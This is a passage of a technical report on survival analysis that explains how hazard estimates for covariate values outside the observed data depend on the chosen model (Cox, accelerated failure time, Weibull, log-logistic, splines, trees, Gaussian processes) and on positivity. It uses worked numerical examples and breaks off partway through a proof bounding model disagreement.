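# Model dependence of hazard estimates outside the observed covariate range

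## Hazards, covariates and what it means to leave the data

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a death, a relapse, a machine failure or a loan default. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate per unit of time at which the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Analysts usually fit an equation that relates the hazard to measured properties of each unit, such as a patient's age or the temperature of a part. The equation gives a hazard for any value of a property, including values that no unit in the data had. For those values, the estimate depends heavily on which equation the analyst chose. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) warned that conclusions from models that fit the data well can rest on convenient assumptions that few people would defend.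 Engineers faced this problem when they had to judge a rocket launch colder than any before it, and people face it now when they ask for risk figures for AI systems more capable than any yet deployed.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

Let T be the time until the event. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit reaches time t without the event. The hazard h(t) comes from a short interval just after t, counting only the units that have got that far:

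h(t) = limit, as d shrinks to 0, of Pr(t ≤ T < t + d, given T ≥ t) / d

Dividing by the length of the interval turns a probability into a rate. A hazard is therefore expressed per unit of time (0.01 per month is the same hazard as 0.12 per year) and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, suggest thinking of it as the number of events to expect for each individual by time t if the event could repeat. Anyone who knows the hazard at every time can work out the survival function, and the reverse. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, derives the link in two steps: the hazard equals minus the slope of log S(t), and summing that slope from time 0, where S(0) = 1, gives

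S(t) = exp(−H(t))

If the hazard is a constant 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. Survival is exp(−0.12) = 0.887, so the probability of the event within the year is about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly figures gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because each month's hazard applies only to units that have not yet had the event. The difference hardly matters at low hazards, but at 0.1 a month, adding gives an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives about 70 percent.

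Real hazards are seldom constant. Clark and colleagues analyse 825 women with ovarian cancer, whose estimated five-year survival was 29 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.24. About a third of the women died in the first year, which contributed roughly 0.4 to the cumulative hazard, compared with about 0.2 a year over the next four years.

### Exposure, censoring and covariates

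Survival data are nearly always incomplete, because some patients are still alive when a study closes and others have moved away or dropped out. Statisticians call these records censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. A machine that runs for thirty months without failing is still evidence of a low hazard, and its thirty months count towards the exposure, the total time that all units spent at risk. Rodríguez's *Censoring and The Likelihood Function* shows that, if the hazard is constant, the value that makes the data most probable is the number of events divided by the exposure. Twelve failures in 1,200 machine-months therefore give an estimate of 0.01 per month. This method assumes that censoring is unrelated to a unit's prospects, which is not true when patients leave a trial because the drug is making them ill.

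A covariate is a measured property on which a unit's hazard may depend. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, the covariate is treatment. Of the patients, 86 had radiotherapy alone and 78 had radiotherapy with chemotherapy. By the end, 81 percent of the first group and 69 percent of the second had relapsed, but these percentages ignore how long patients stayed well before relapsing. In an analysis that accounts for time, the hazard of relapse with chemotherapy is 0.58 times the hazard without it, a larger difference than the percentages suggest.

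The baseline hazard is the hazard over time for a unit whose covariates are at their reference values, which in this trial could be radiotherapy alone. A covariate with two values needs only one more number, here the ratio 0.58. A covariate such as dose or temperature can take any value on a scale, so the analyst has to choose a functional form, an equation for how the hazard changes with the covariate. Each extra unit of the covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor in a log-linear form and adds the same amount to it in a linear form. The analyst has to make a choice of this kind in all the standard families of survival models, including Cox and accelerated failure time models.

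### Later times and unseen covariate values

An analyst can leave the data by asking about times later than anyone was under observation, and the answer can then depend heavily on the model. In *Long-Term Tail Modeling in Survival Analysis via Extended Generalized Pareto Distributions*, Janotti, Henriques-Rodrigues and Pedroso de Lima (2026) fitted three versions of one model to 2,982 heart-failure patients in São Paulo, of whom 1,286 died during follow-up. They checked the fits against the Kaplan–Meier curve, an estimate of survival that assumes no equation and is flat after the last recorded death. All three versions stayed inside the curve's confidence bands but differed greatly beyond it. The parameter that governs how survival declines at long times was −0.37 in one version, which implies that nobody can survive past a fixed limit, about 51 years on the fitted values. In another it was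 1.97, which implies a tail so heavy that the average survival time is infinite. At long enough times, the hazard increases without limit in the first of these versions and falls towards zero in the second.

The data may also not cover every covariate value of interest. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives the example of using a drug trial in adults to answer a question about infants. In this case, even the infants' hazard on the first day is unknown. Following the adults for another ten years would provide data on later times, but answering the question about infants would still require data on infants or some knowledge of how the drug works. The rest of this report is about hazards at covariate values that nobody in the data had.

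### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

The support of a covariate is the set of values that the data-generating process can produce. Pfister and Bühlmann define interpolation as inference at a value inside the support and extrapolation as inference at a value outside it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, find this definition too restrictive for practical work, because a finite sample may contain nothing near a value inside the support. They describe a second convention, common in the study of extremes, that defines extrapolation relative to the range of the observed sample.

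Suppose a hospital admits only adults, and the oldest patient in a sample of 300 is 84. Age 90 is outside the sample but within the support, so a larger sample will probably reach it. Age ten is outside both, so sampling more of the hospital's patients won't help. Here extrapolation means estimating at a covariate value outside the region the data cover, which includes both cases. With one covariate, that region runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. With several, King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the observed points.

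Regions without data hold no information, as Engelke and colleagues put it, so any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions. A parametric model fixes the equation in advance and estimates only a few numbers in it. Pfister and Bühlmann explain that extrapolating with such a model is easy because the analyst has already assumed that the equation holds everywhere. An analyst who uses a more flexible method also adopts a functional form outside the data, perhaps without noticing. A tree ensemble, a common machine-learning method, extends its prediction there as a constant, and some other methods continue in a straight line.

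### Model dependence

King and Zeng use American presidential approval as an example. From US data over time, an analyst could estimate fairly well how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, but nobody should expect a precise, evidence-based answer for a rise of 200 points. The software returns a result in both cases, because the analyst only puts a different number into the same fitted equation. A log-linear hazard model can give extreme results this way. If each unit of a covariate raises the hazard by 10 percent, an increase of 2 units multiplies it by 1.21 and an increase of 200 units multiplies it by about 190 million.

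A rise of 200 points is so absurd that any competent analyst would refuse the question. Intermediate values are harder to judge, and King and Zeng ask whether the same data can support estimates for inflation of 10, 20 or 30 percent. The usual output of a statistics package doesn't show where the answer stops coming from the data. They explain that analysts write a functional form as if it held globally, for every value of the covariate, but can verify it only locally, in or near the observed data.

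They measure the problem by model dependence, the difference between the estimates from models that fit the observed data about equally well. In an invented example, a firm runs pumps at loads of 0, 1 and 2 on some scale, for 100,000 pump-months at each load, and records 1,000, 1,210 and 1,440 failures. An analyst fits a log-linear and a linear hazard model to these counts by maximum likelihood, treating the hazard as constant over time.

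| Load | Failures recorded | Log-linear form | Linear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,003 | 997 |
| 1 | 1,210 | 1,203 | 1,217 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,443 | 1,436 |
| 10 | no data | 6,180 | 3,190 |
| 20 | no data | 38,100 | 5,390 |

*Failures per 100,000 pump-months*

At load 1, where the two forms differ most within the data, each form's prediction is off from the recorded count by 7. A count of that size would vary by about 35 in either direction by chance alone, so the data are no basis for preferring either form. Their hazard estimates differ by a factor of two at load 10 and a factor of seven at load 20. At load 20, the estimated probability of failure within a year is 99 percent under one form and 48 percent under the other.

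### Why the confidence interval gives no warning

The confidence interval for a hazard estimate widens as the covariate moves away from the data, but it does not account for uncertainty about the model's form. At load 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 18,000 to 81,000 failures per 100,000 pump-months for the log-linear form and from about 4,500 to 6,300 for the linear form. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one of them is wrong.

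The 95 percent is the share of intervals, over very many studies, that would contain the true value if every assumption behind the computation were correct, as Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The functional form is one of those assumptions, so the interval measures uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but not about the equation itself. Close to the data, this omission does little harm because a badly wrong form would fit poorly. King and Zeng make the same point with a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the data but diverge farther out, where the curve falls outside the line's confidence interval.

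Collecting more data of the same kind can make matters worse. If the firm ran ten times as many pumps at the same three loads and found the same failure rates, the log-linear interval at load 20 would shrink to roughly 30,000 to 48,000 and the linear one to 5,100 to 5,700. The counts would still not separate the two forms, so the analyst would have two much more precise answers that remain incompatible. Comparing the fits more closely does not help either, because they cover loads 0 to 2 and the question is about load 20. King and Zeng call the search for a better model futile in this situation, unless the analyst also has better data, better theory or a different question.

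A careful analyst first works out what the equation implies at the covariate value in question, then checks whether the data reach that value. If they do not, the analyst refits with rival forms that match the data about as well, sees how far the estimates spread, and only then decides whether averaging them makes sense. If the spread is too wide to use, the analyst replaces the single form with bounds or with outside knowledge of the mechanism. Where the records contain no events, the analyst uses the exposure to put an upper limit on the hazard and applies that limit only to the conditions under which the exposure accumulated.

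## Writing out what each survival model assumes beyond the data

Judging an extrapolated hazard starts with writing out the model's equation and substituting the covariate value. Most applied work uses the Cox model, accelerated failure time models, or the Weibull and log-logistic families.

### The Cox model

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, introduced the model that now dominates medical survival analysis. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, put its citations in the medical database PubMed at more than 30,000. With a single covariate x, the model is

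h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(bx)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, which is the hazard at x = 0, and b is a coefficient to estimate. The log hazard is linear in x, and each extra unit of x multiplies the hazard by the same factor, exp(b), at every time t. Statisticians therefore call this a proportional hazards model.

Cox wanted to estimate b without assuming anything about h0(t). He reasoned that a period with no failures carries no information about b, because the baseline hazard might simply have been zero then. He therefore used only the moments at which a unit failed and considered which of the units still at risk it was. Under the model, the probability that it was unit j is

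exp(b xj) / (sum of exp(b xi) over all units i still at risk)

The baseline hazard multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The partial likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all failures, and the estimate of b is the value that maximizes it.

Cox's own example has 42 leukaemia patients in remission, half on a drug (x = 0) and half in a control group (x = 1). His estimate of b is 1.65, so the estimated hazard of relapse was 5.21 times as high in the control group. In week 7, 17 patients on the drug and 12 controls were still at risk, and one patient on the drug relapsed. Each patient on the drug has weight 1 and each control has weight 5.21, for a total of 79.5. The model therefore gave a probability of 17/79.5, or 21 percent, that a relapse that week would be in the drug group.

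The partial likelihood leaves out the baseline, so estimating an actual hazard takes a second step. In the discussion printed with Cox's paper, Norman Breslow proposed estimating the cumulative baseline hazard by dividing the number of failures at each failure time by the same sum of weights, then adding the results. Week 7 contributes 1/79.5 = 0.0126. The running total can take whatever shape over time the failures produce. Andersen and colleagues complain that many published analyses report the coefficients without the baseline, which lets readers compute hazard ratios but not absolute risk.

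The lecture notes *Proportional Hazards Models* call the model semiparametric because it estimates parameters for the covariates but leaves the baseline unspecified. The model is therefore flexible only in how the hazard changes over time. Its dependence on x has a fixed form with one adjustable number. This restriction does no harm in the leukaemia trial, because x takes two values and any form with one free number can match one ratio. For a continuous covariate, it is a strong assumption. Therneau and Grambsch (2000) point out in *Functional Form* that it forces the ratio of risks between ages 45 and 50 to equal the ratio between 80 and 85. Biological data often have thresholds instead. A risk might not begin to rise until after 65, or might rise and then fall.

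Cox noted that any known function of x and b could replace bx in exp(bx), that he needed some form to state conclusions concisely, and that any such form is provisional and needs checking against the data. Two discussants from the World Health Organization, Meshalkin and Kagan, tried two forms. They had followed 684 men for up to ten years, with 66 cardiovascular deaths, and wanted to know how quickly a single blood pressure reading loses its predictive power. One form shrinks the effect by a constant percentage each year, and the other divides it by a number that grows steadily with time. The two gave nearly the same result. But if each form halves the effect by year ten, the first leaves a sixteenth of it at year forty and the second leaves a fifth.

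Newer models that are more flexible in time often treat covariates the same way. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (2025) describes one that models the hazard over time as a weighted sum of smooth bumps. In its proportional hazards version, a covariate only rescales the whole curve. In a looser version, the covariate can also change the weights, but the logarithm of the ratio between any two weights is linear in x. If the slopes differ, one weight approaches 1 as x grows and the others approach 0, so at extreme values the hazard curve has nearly the shape of a single bump. The additive hazards model, which Andersen and colleagues describe as very flexible, adds a term β(t)x to the baseline and leaves both functions of time unspecified. Its hazard is still linear in x, and they note that the estimated hazard can become negative.

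### Standard errors and diagnostic checks

In a Cox model, the log of the hazard ratio between two units is b times the distance between them in x, so its standard error is the standard error of b times the same distance. *Proportional hazards assumption*, a section of an online textbook, fits a Cox model of preterm birth with a coefficient of 0.0313 per year of the mother's age and a standard error of 0.0120. Multiplying both numbers by the difference in age gives the following results.

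| Age difference | Log hazard ratio | Standard error | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.031 | 0.012 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| 10 years | 0.313 | 0.120 | 1.37 | 1.08 to 1.73 |
| 30 years | 0.940 | 0.361 | 2.56 | 1.26 to 5.19 |

The interval widens only because any error in b is multiplied by thirty at a distance of thirty years, and it would widen in the same way if the true effect of age levelled off at 35. The estimate is 2.6 times its standard error in every row, so the p value is 0.009 at any distance. An effect that is statistically significant inside the data therefore stays significant however far the analyst extrapolates.

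The usual diagnostic test does not help either, because it only checks whether a coefficient changes over time. In the preterm birth model, the mother's age passes with a p value of 0.37, which supports proportional hazards but is no evidence about the shape of the age effect. Andersen and colleagues list linearity on the log hazard as a separate basic assumption. To check it, an analyst can plot martingale residuals against the covariate. These are the differences between the number of events each unit had and the number the model predicted, and a trend in them suggests that the assumed form is wrong. Andersen and colleagues also warn that an effect that changes over time can look like a nonlinear one, and vice versa.

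Such checks can find a misfit only where there are data. *Hybrid methods for missing categorical covariates in Cox model* (2025) compares six forms for each of three patient measurements, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The logarithm scored best for age. For respiratory rate and blood sodium, the other forms improved the score so little that the paper keeps the linear form for simplicity. This is sensible for patients like those in the data, but the choice would matter a great deal for a patient far outside the range, because one alternative, the inverse form exp(b/x), levels off as x grows, while the linear form exp(bx) grows or shrinks exponentially.

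Transforming covariates is also a common remedy when a few extreme values distort a Cox model. Jackson and Cox (Trevor Cox, not the model's inventor) report in *A Robust Parameterization for Unbounded Covariates Within the Cox Proportional Hazards Model* (2014) that such values can make the hazard ratio extremely large. The simplest transformation is to take the logarithm of x, which turns exp(bx) into exp(b log x), or x to the power b. This replaces an exponential curve with a power curve at every value of x, including those with no data.

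### Accelerated failure time models

An accelerated failure time model assumes that a covariate changes the speed at which a unit ages. A unit with covariate x at time t has the same probability of having survived as a reference unit at time t exp(ax):

S(t|x) = S0(t exp(ax))

The quantity t exp(ax) is the unit's clock time. Taking minus the slope of log S(t|x) gives the hazard:

h(t|x) = exp(ax) h0(t exp(ax))

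The factor exp(ax) appears twice because the subject goes through more baseline time each year and is also further along the baseline curve. Rodríguez (2001), in *Parametric Survival Models*, compares this to dog years. If the factor is two, a subject of any age faces double the risk of a reference subject who is twice as old.

Extrapolating in x therefore also means extrapolating in time. Suppose the clock speed doubles with each unit of x, follow-up lasts five years and the data cover x from 0 to 1. Units at x = 1 reach clock time 10 by the end of the study, so the data can show the baseline hazard up to clock time 10. At x = 3 the clock runs eight times as fast, and the hazard at year 2 is 8 × h0(16), which depends on a part of the baseline that no unit reached. The observed part of the baseline covers only the first 1.25 years at x = 3 and less than four days at x = 10. In a Cox model,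 the hazard at x = 3 and year 2 is h0(2) × exp(3b), and year 2 is well inside the follow-up. Both models assume that the effect of x continues unchanged, but the accelerated model also needs an assumption about the tail of the baseline.

*Extrapolation before imputation reduces bias when imputing censored covariates* (2022) considers several ways to continue Breslow's estimate past its last point. The analyst can hold survival at its last value, drop it to zero at once or attach an exponential curve. If half of the reference units in the example above survive to clock time 10, the probability that a unit at x = 3 survives two years is 50 percent when survival is held, zero when it is dropped and 33 percent with the exponential curve.

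Grama and Jaunâtre (2018), in *Estimation of Extreme Survival Probabilities with Cox Model*, use a tail from extreme value theory, where the hazard beyond some threshold is 1/(θt) for a constant θ. In their Cox model, the factor exp(bx) multiplies the whole tail, so the hazard keeps rising with x. An accelerated failure time model would multiply both time and the hazard by exp(ax). These factors would cancel in the tail, leaving a hazard of 1/(θt) for every x once the rescaled time t exp(ax) passes the threshold.

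The choice of model also affects how precise an extrapolation looks. *survextrap* (2023), which presents a software package for survival extrapolation, fits three models to data from a trial with two treatment groups. One assumes proportional hazards, one relaxes that assumption and one models the groups separately. They fit the data about equally well and give similar survival estimates over five years. Over twenty years, the uncertainty intervals are narrowest under proportional hazards and widest with separate groups, because the stricter model rules out more possibilities in advance.

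Knowledge of how failures happen can favour one model over another. Cox discusses accelerated life testing, in which engineers run parts under high stress to learn quickly about normal use. Suppose that shocks accumulate until they exceed a part's tolerance and that stress changes only how often shocks arrive. Stress then rescales the time to failure, as an accelerated failure time model assumes. If instead the part ages independently of stress and its hazard is an ageing term times a stress term, the hazards are proportional. Cox warns that any stable relation between stress levels requires the same physical process at each level, which is likely only when one mode of failure predominates. Both models would fail if extrapolated to a stress level where a new mode takes over.

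Physics can also suggest the scale for the covariate. For failures caused by heat, Cox mentions a model in which the log hazard is linear in the reciprocal of absolute temperature. Suppose a part's hazard doubles between 300 and 310 kelvin. If the log hazard is linear in temperature, the hazard at 400 kelvin is 1,024 times the hazard at 300. If it is linear in the reciprocal, the factor is about 215. Assuming a log-linear form therefore does little to constrain the hazard at an extreme value until the analyst also fixes the scale of x.

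### The Weibull and log-logistic models

Fully parametric models specify the baseline as well as the covariate effect. The Weibull baseline hazard is

h0(t) = pλ(λt)^(p−1)

where λ sets the time scale and p is the shape parameter. The hazard rises over time if p is above 1, stays constant if p equals 1 and falls if p is below 1. Speeding up the clock by exp(ax) gives

exp(ax) pλ(λt exp(ax))^(p−1) = exp(apx) h0(t)

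The right-hand side is a proportional hazards model with b = ap, so the Weibull belongs to both families. Rodríguez proves that no other distribution does. He also notes that with p = 2, doubling the hazard speeds up time by only about 40 percent, because time is scaled by the square root of 2.

Breheny's lecture slides, *Accelerated Failure Time Models*, explain the result with a graph of the log hazard against log time, with the hazard measured per unit of log time. Proportional hazards move the curve up or down, while acceleration moves it sideways. The two movements can produce the same result only when the curve is a straight line, which is the Weibull case. In Breheny's example of patients with cirrhosis, the Weibull fit implies both that each higher disease stage shortens survival time by 35 percent and that it multiplies the hazard by about 1.9.

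Cox points out that if the data look Weibull, whether the covariate multiplies the hazard or accelerates time cannot be determined from failure times alone. The distinction matters outside the data if the baseline stops following the Weibull curve at some later accelerated time, because only the accelerated-time model would use that part of the curve.

When a is positive, the Weibull hazard at any fixed time rises without limit as x grows. The log-logistic hazard does not. Its baseline is

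h0(t) = pλ(λt)^(p−1) / (1 + (λt)^p)

and survival is 1 / (1 + (λt)^p). In an accelerated model, the covariate replaces λ with λ exp(ax). Rearranging the formula gives

h(t|x) = (p/t) × (1 − S(t|x))

The hazard is p/t times the share of units that have already failed. As x grows, that share approaches 1, so the hazard levels off at p/t.

The two hazards are nearly equal when few units have failed, because the denominator in the log-logistic formula is then close to 1. In an invented example, p is 1.5, (λt)^p is 0.01 at one year when x = 0, and each one-unit increase in x doubles (λt)^p.

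| x | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0150 | 0.0149 |
| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 1.37 |

*Hazard per year at t = 1 year*

If the data cover x from 0 to 1, the two models differ by at most 2 percent at one year, and detecting that difference would take thousands of events. At x = 10, they differ by a factor of 11. Rare events make the problem worse because the models' predictions diverge only once a large share of units has failed.

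Extreme values of x can still be dangerous in the log-logistic model, even though its hazard cannot exceed p/t. About 91 percent of units at x = 10 have failed within the year, and the hazard of 1.37 applies to the remainder. With p above 1, the hazard rises to a peak and then falls, and a larger x makes the peak earlier and higher. Since p/t is large when t is small, the hazard in the first days can be very high. Anyone who quotes a single log-logistic hazard at an extreme covariate value should also state the time it applies to.

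### Three curves through the same rates

The effect of the functional form is easiest to see when the hazard is constant over time. In another invented example, an operator runs systems at four levels of a covariate, x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, for 1,000 system-years each, and records 10, 12, 14 and 17 events. An analyst draws three curves through the first and last rates, so that all three give exactly 10 events per 1,000 system-years at level 1 and 17 at level 4:

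- Power: 10 × x^0.383
- Linear: 10 + 2.33 × (x − 1)
- Log-linear: 10 × 1.194^(x − 1)

Each can serve as the covariate part of a proportional hazards model. Using the logarithm of x as the covariate in a Cox model gives the power curve.

| Level | Events recorded | Power | Linear | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 12 | no data | 26 | 36 | 70 |
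| 20 | no data | 31 | 54 | 288 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years*

At levels 2 and 3, every curve is within 1.2 events of the observed count. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, which here is about 3.5 or more. The log-linear curve comes closest to both counts, but the differences between the curves are far too small to be evidence for it. At level 20, the probability of an event within a year is about 3 percent on the power curve, 5 percent on the linear curve and 25 percent on the log-linear curve.

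More exposure at the same levels would separate the curves very slowly, while a short period of observation near the level of interest can separate them much faster. The linear and log-linear curves differ by only 0.4 events per 1,000 system-years at level 2. Even an analyst who knew the rates at levels 1 and 4 exactly would need about 300,000 system-years at level 2 before that gap reached two standard deviations. At level 12, fewer than 200 system-years would be enough.

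With only 53 events, sampling error is also a serious problem. Fitting the log-linear form to all four counts by maximum likelihood gives a slope of 0.175 (standard error 0.124), so the data do not rule out a flat hazard. The 95 percent interval at level 20 runs from about 4 to 19,000 events per 1,000 system-years and contains all three estimates.

Analysts have faced the same choice with real data, such as data on cancer among workers exposed to ethylene oxide. A level with no events is a further problem, because a power or log-linear curve can never pass through a rate of zero.

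### Splines, trees and Gaussian processes

Flexible methods also impose a functional form outside the data. Common flexible methods applied to the same four rates give estimates at level 20 that differ by a factor of about 36.

| Method | Level 12 | Level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spline through the log rates | 89 | 464 |
| Natural spline through the rates | 43 | 69 |
| Tree ensemble | about 17 or less | about 17 or less |
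| Gaussian process with a constant mean | 13 | 13 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years*

Andersen and colleagues suggest splines as one way to relax the linearity assumption. A cubic spline joins pieces of cubic curve at points called knots, and a natural spline must also be straight beyond the outermost knots. In a hazard model, the spline usually describes the log hazard. A straight line on the log scale is an exponential curve on the original scale, so the flexible model becomes log-linear outside the range of the data.

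The slope of that line depends mainly on the observations nearest the edge. The spline in the table passes through all four log rates, and its slope at level 4 is 0.207 per level, steeper than the average of 0.177 over the whole range. If the operator had recorded 16 events at level 4 instead of 17, the slope would be 0.130 and the estimate at level 20 would fall from 464 to 128. Analysts usually smooth a spline instead of passing it through every point. Smoothing makes the spline less sensitive to one event, but it is still a straight line beyond the last knot.

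A tree ensemble's predictions stay flat beyond the data because each regression tree splits the range of x into intervals and predicts one value for each interval. The last interval has no upper end, so levels 5, 20 and 500 all get the same prediction as level 4. Averaging many trees does not change this. In the example, a tree ensemble would predict at most about 17 events per 1,000 system-years, and probably fewer, because some trees would group level 4 with lower levels. An analyst who uses it at level 20 assumes that the hazard stops rising at the edge of the data, although the observed rates rise throughout the data.

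A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as random, with a mean that the analyst chooses and a correlation between any two points that usually fades with distance. Near the data, the observed rates move the estimate away from the mean. Their effect weakens as the correlation fades, so the estimate returns to the mean far from the data. In one example, the process describes the log rate, its mean is the average of the four observed log rates, and the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/8). At level 12, eight levels past the data, the correlation with the nearest observation is about 0.0003, and the estimate is back to 13 events per 1,000 system-years, which is lower than the rate the operator recorded at level 4.

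Unlike the standard error of a Cox model, the uncertainty of a Gaussian process grows at first and then levels off at the spread the analyst assumed or estimated for the whole curve. If that spread is 0.5 on the log scale, the 95 percent interval is about 5 to 35 at level 12 and every higher level, which excludes the linear and log-linear estimates at levels 12 and 20. A process with a straight line as its mean would instead return to that line, whose slope the analyst chose or estimated from the same four rates.

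## Checking whether the data reach the question: positivity and the convex hull

It is easy to see that level 20 of a single covariate is outside data that stop at level 4, but with several covariates, a combination of values can be far from every observation even though each value is common on its own. Analysts can check for this before fitting a model or observing any events, because the check uses only the covariates. They need to know whether the process behind the data could have produced the combination, and how far it is from the combinations in the sample.

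### Positivity in the population and in the sample

Positivity is the condition that every covariate value asked about has a chance of appearing in the data. Epidemiologists usually state it for an action A, such as a treatment, given the other covariates Z. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate two versions of it. Deterministic positivity is a condition on the population:

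Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0, for every action a in the comparison and every z that occurs in the population

The small constant ε excludes probabilities that are above zero but negligible. In a hazard model, A can be the covariate that the analyst wants to set to a new value, and Z is everything else in the model. If units with Z = z can never have A = a, no group's average outcome could answer the question. The quantity is then not identified, which means that without further assumptions, even unlimited data would fit more than one answer. Zivich and colleagues give the example of the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. Giving penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy is a less strict case, because hospitals do make mistakes. The probability is not quite zero, but it may be too small to be useful.

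Stochastic positivity requires that, among the sampled units with Z = z, the share with A = a is above zero. A deterministic violation always causes a stochastic one, because a value that cannot occur cannot be in the sample. When a stochastic violation occurs without a deterministic one, the value could have occurred but is missing from these data, and the problem is one of estimation.

An empty cell in a table could mean that a combination never occurs in the population or that it is only missing from the sample. Zivich and colleagues show this with a sample of 246 people, classified by two yes-or-no covariates. Fifteen people have neither characteristic, and all fifteen took the action. The sample could come from a population in which such people always take it, or from one in which 1 percent of them do not. In the second case, a group of fifteen would include nobody without the action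 86 percent of the time, although Zivich and colleagues call this case unlucky. The group would need about 300 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who did not take the action. Only background knowledge can settle which population the sample came from.

To fill the empty cell, Zivich and colleagues suggest a logistic regression with a separate effect for each of the two covariates and no interaction between them. Fitted to their counts, it puts the chance of not taking the action at about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent in one population and zero in the other. A more flexible method still needs an assumption. They report that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives nearly the same answer as the logistic regression if each tree's final groups must contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can return a probability of zero, and the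 treatment effect then cannot be calculated, because the formula divides by that probability.

Continuous covariates blur the distinction further. A finite sample misses almost every value of a continuous covariate, so stochastic positivity, taken literally, fails nearly everywhere. Ring and Schomaker (2025) conclude in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* that the useful question is how much we can learn about one value from data at another. Someone 1.81 metres tall is a good guide to how someone 1.80 metres tall will do in a job interview, but a much worse guide to whether that person can walk through a 1.80-metre door without bending down.

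Ring and Schomaker also consider deterministic violations extremely rare, because even forbidden treatments are sometimes given. Their argument is reasonable for treatments that already exist, but weaker when the covariate value did not exist during data collection. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, deal with models that hospitals fit before a new treatment arrives and use afterwards. They require that every combination of covariates that could occur among the later patients could also have occurred among the earlier ones. If the earlier hospital never treated a certain type of tumour and the model has tumour location as a covariate, the model cannot make a prediction for patients with that tumour. With a numerical covariate such as age, the model still returns a prediction for unobserved values, so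 the violation is easier to miss.

### Positivity among units still at risk

A hazard depends on time as well as on covariates, so the data must cover both. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) writes the cumulative hazard at given covariate values by adding up, over time, the ratio

(expected events at time u) / (expected number still at risk at time u)

If nobody with those covariate values is still at risk at time u, the ratio is zero divided by zero. For example, if a firm retires every pump running at load 2 after six months, the hazard at load 2 in month nine is not identified, even though load 2 is in the data. *adjustedCurves* (2024), which presents software for survival curves, states the corresponding condition on censoring, which is that the probability of remaining uncensored up to time t must be positive at each covariate level.

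Failures also reduce the number of units at risk. If 400 units have a constant hazard of 2 per year, about one is expected to remain after three years. The most dangerous covariate values therefore tend to have the least data at later times. These gaps are hard to see in a Cox model because all covariate values share one baseline hazard. The model's estimate for load 2 in month nine would come from pumps at other loads and the assumption that hazards stay proportional.

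If a covariate can change during follow-up, positivity must hold at every step. For patients who attend regular visits, Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, states the condition as follows: at each visit, patients still at risk must have a positive probability of every exposure level, whatever their history. Spreafico simulated studies in which patients in poor health rarely went untreated, and estimated the hazard by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the exposure they received. In the simplest version of this method, an untreated patient who had a 1 percent chance of going untreated counts as 100 patients. Even minor shortages of untreated patients could make the estimates unstable and biased. Capping the largest weights, a common remedy, could also introduce bias.

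### Why a perfect fit inside the data does not help outside

Even unlimited data inside the covered region would not reveal the curve outside it. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*. They consider a trial that admits only people with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is below some limit, while the target population has no such limit. Even if the researchers knew exactly how the treatment effect varies with the cell count below the limit, many different curves could continue above it, and the trial data could not rule out any of them.

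The same applies to the pumps. Even if the firm knew the exact hazard at every load from 0 to 2, the curve could bend at load 3, for example because a bearing starts to overheat. The analyst has to assume a form for the curve there or bring in information from elsewhere, as synthesis estimators do.

### A ceiling on how far two models can disagree

King and Zeng prove an upper bound on how much two models can disagree, and this bound grows with distance from the data. Let g1 and g2 be two fitted curves, such as two hazard functions, let x be the covariate value of interest, and let x* be a point at the centre of the data or of a large cluster of data near x. The proof assumes that the curves give about the same value at x*, although neither has to fit well in any absolute sense. It also assumes that each curve has limited steepness (a Lipschitz condition). Between any two points in a region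 containing the data and x, g1 changes by at most L1 times the distance between them, and g2 by at most L2 times that distance.

The proof has three steps.

1. Add and subtract the values of both curves at x*:

   g1(x) − g2(x) = [g1(x) − g1(x*)] − [g2(x) − g2(x*)] + [g1(x*) − g2(x*)]

2. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts:

   |g1(x) − g2(x)| ≤ |g1(x) − g1(x*)| + |g2(x) − g2(x*)| + |g1(x*) − g2(x*)|

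3. Apply the steepness limits to the first two parts. The third is approximately zero by assumption, which leaves

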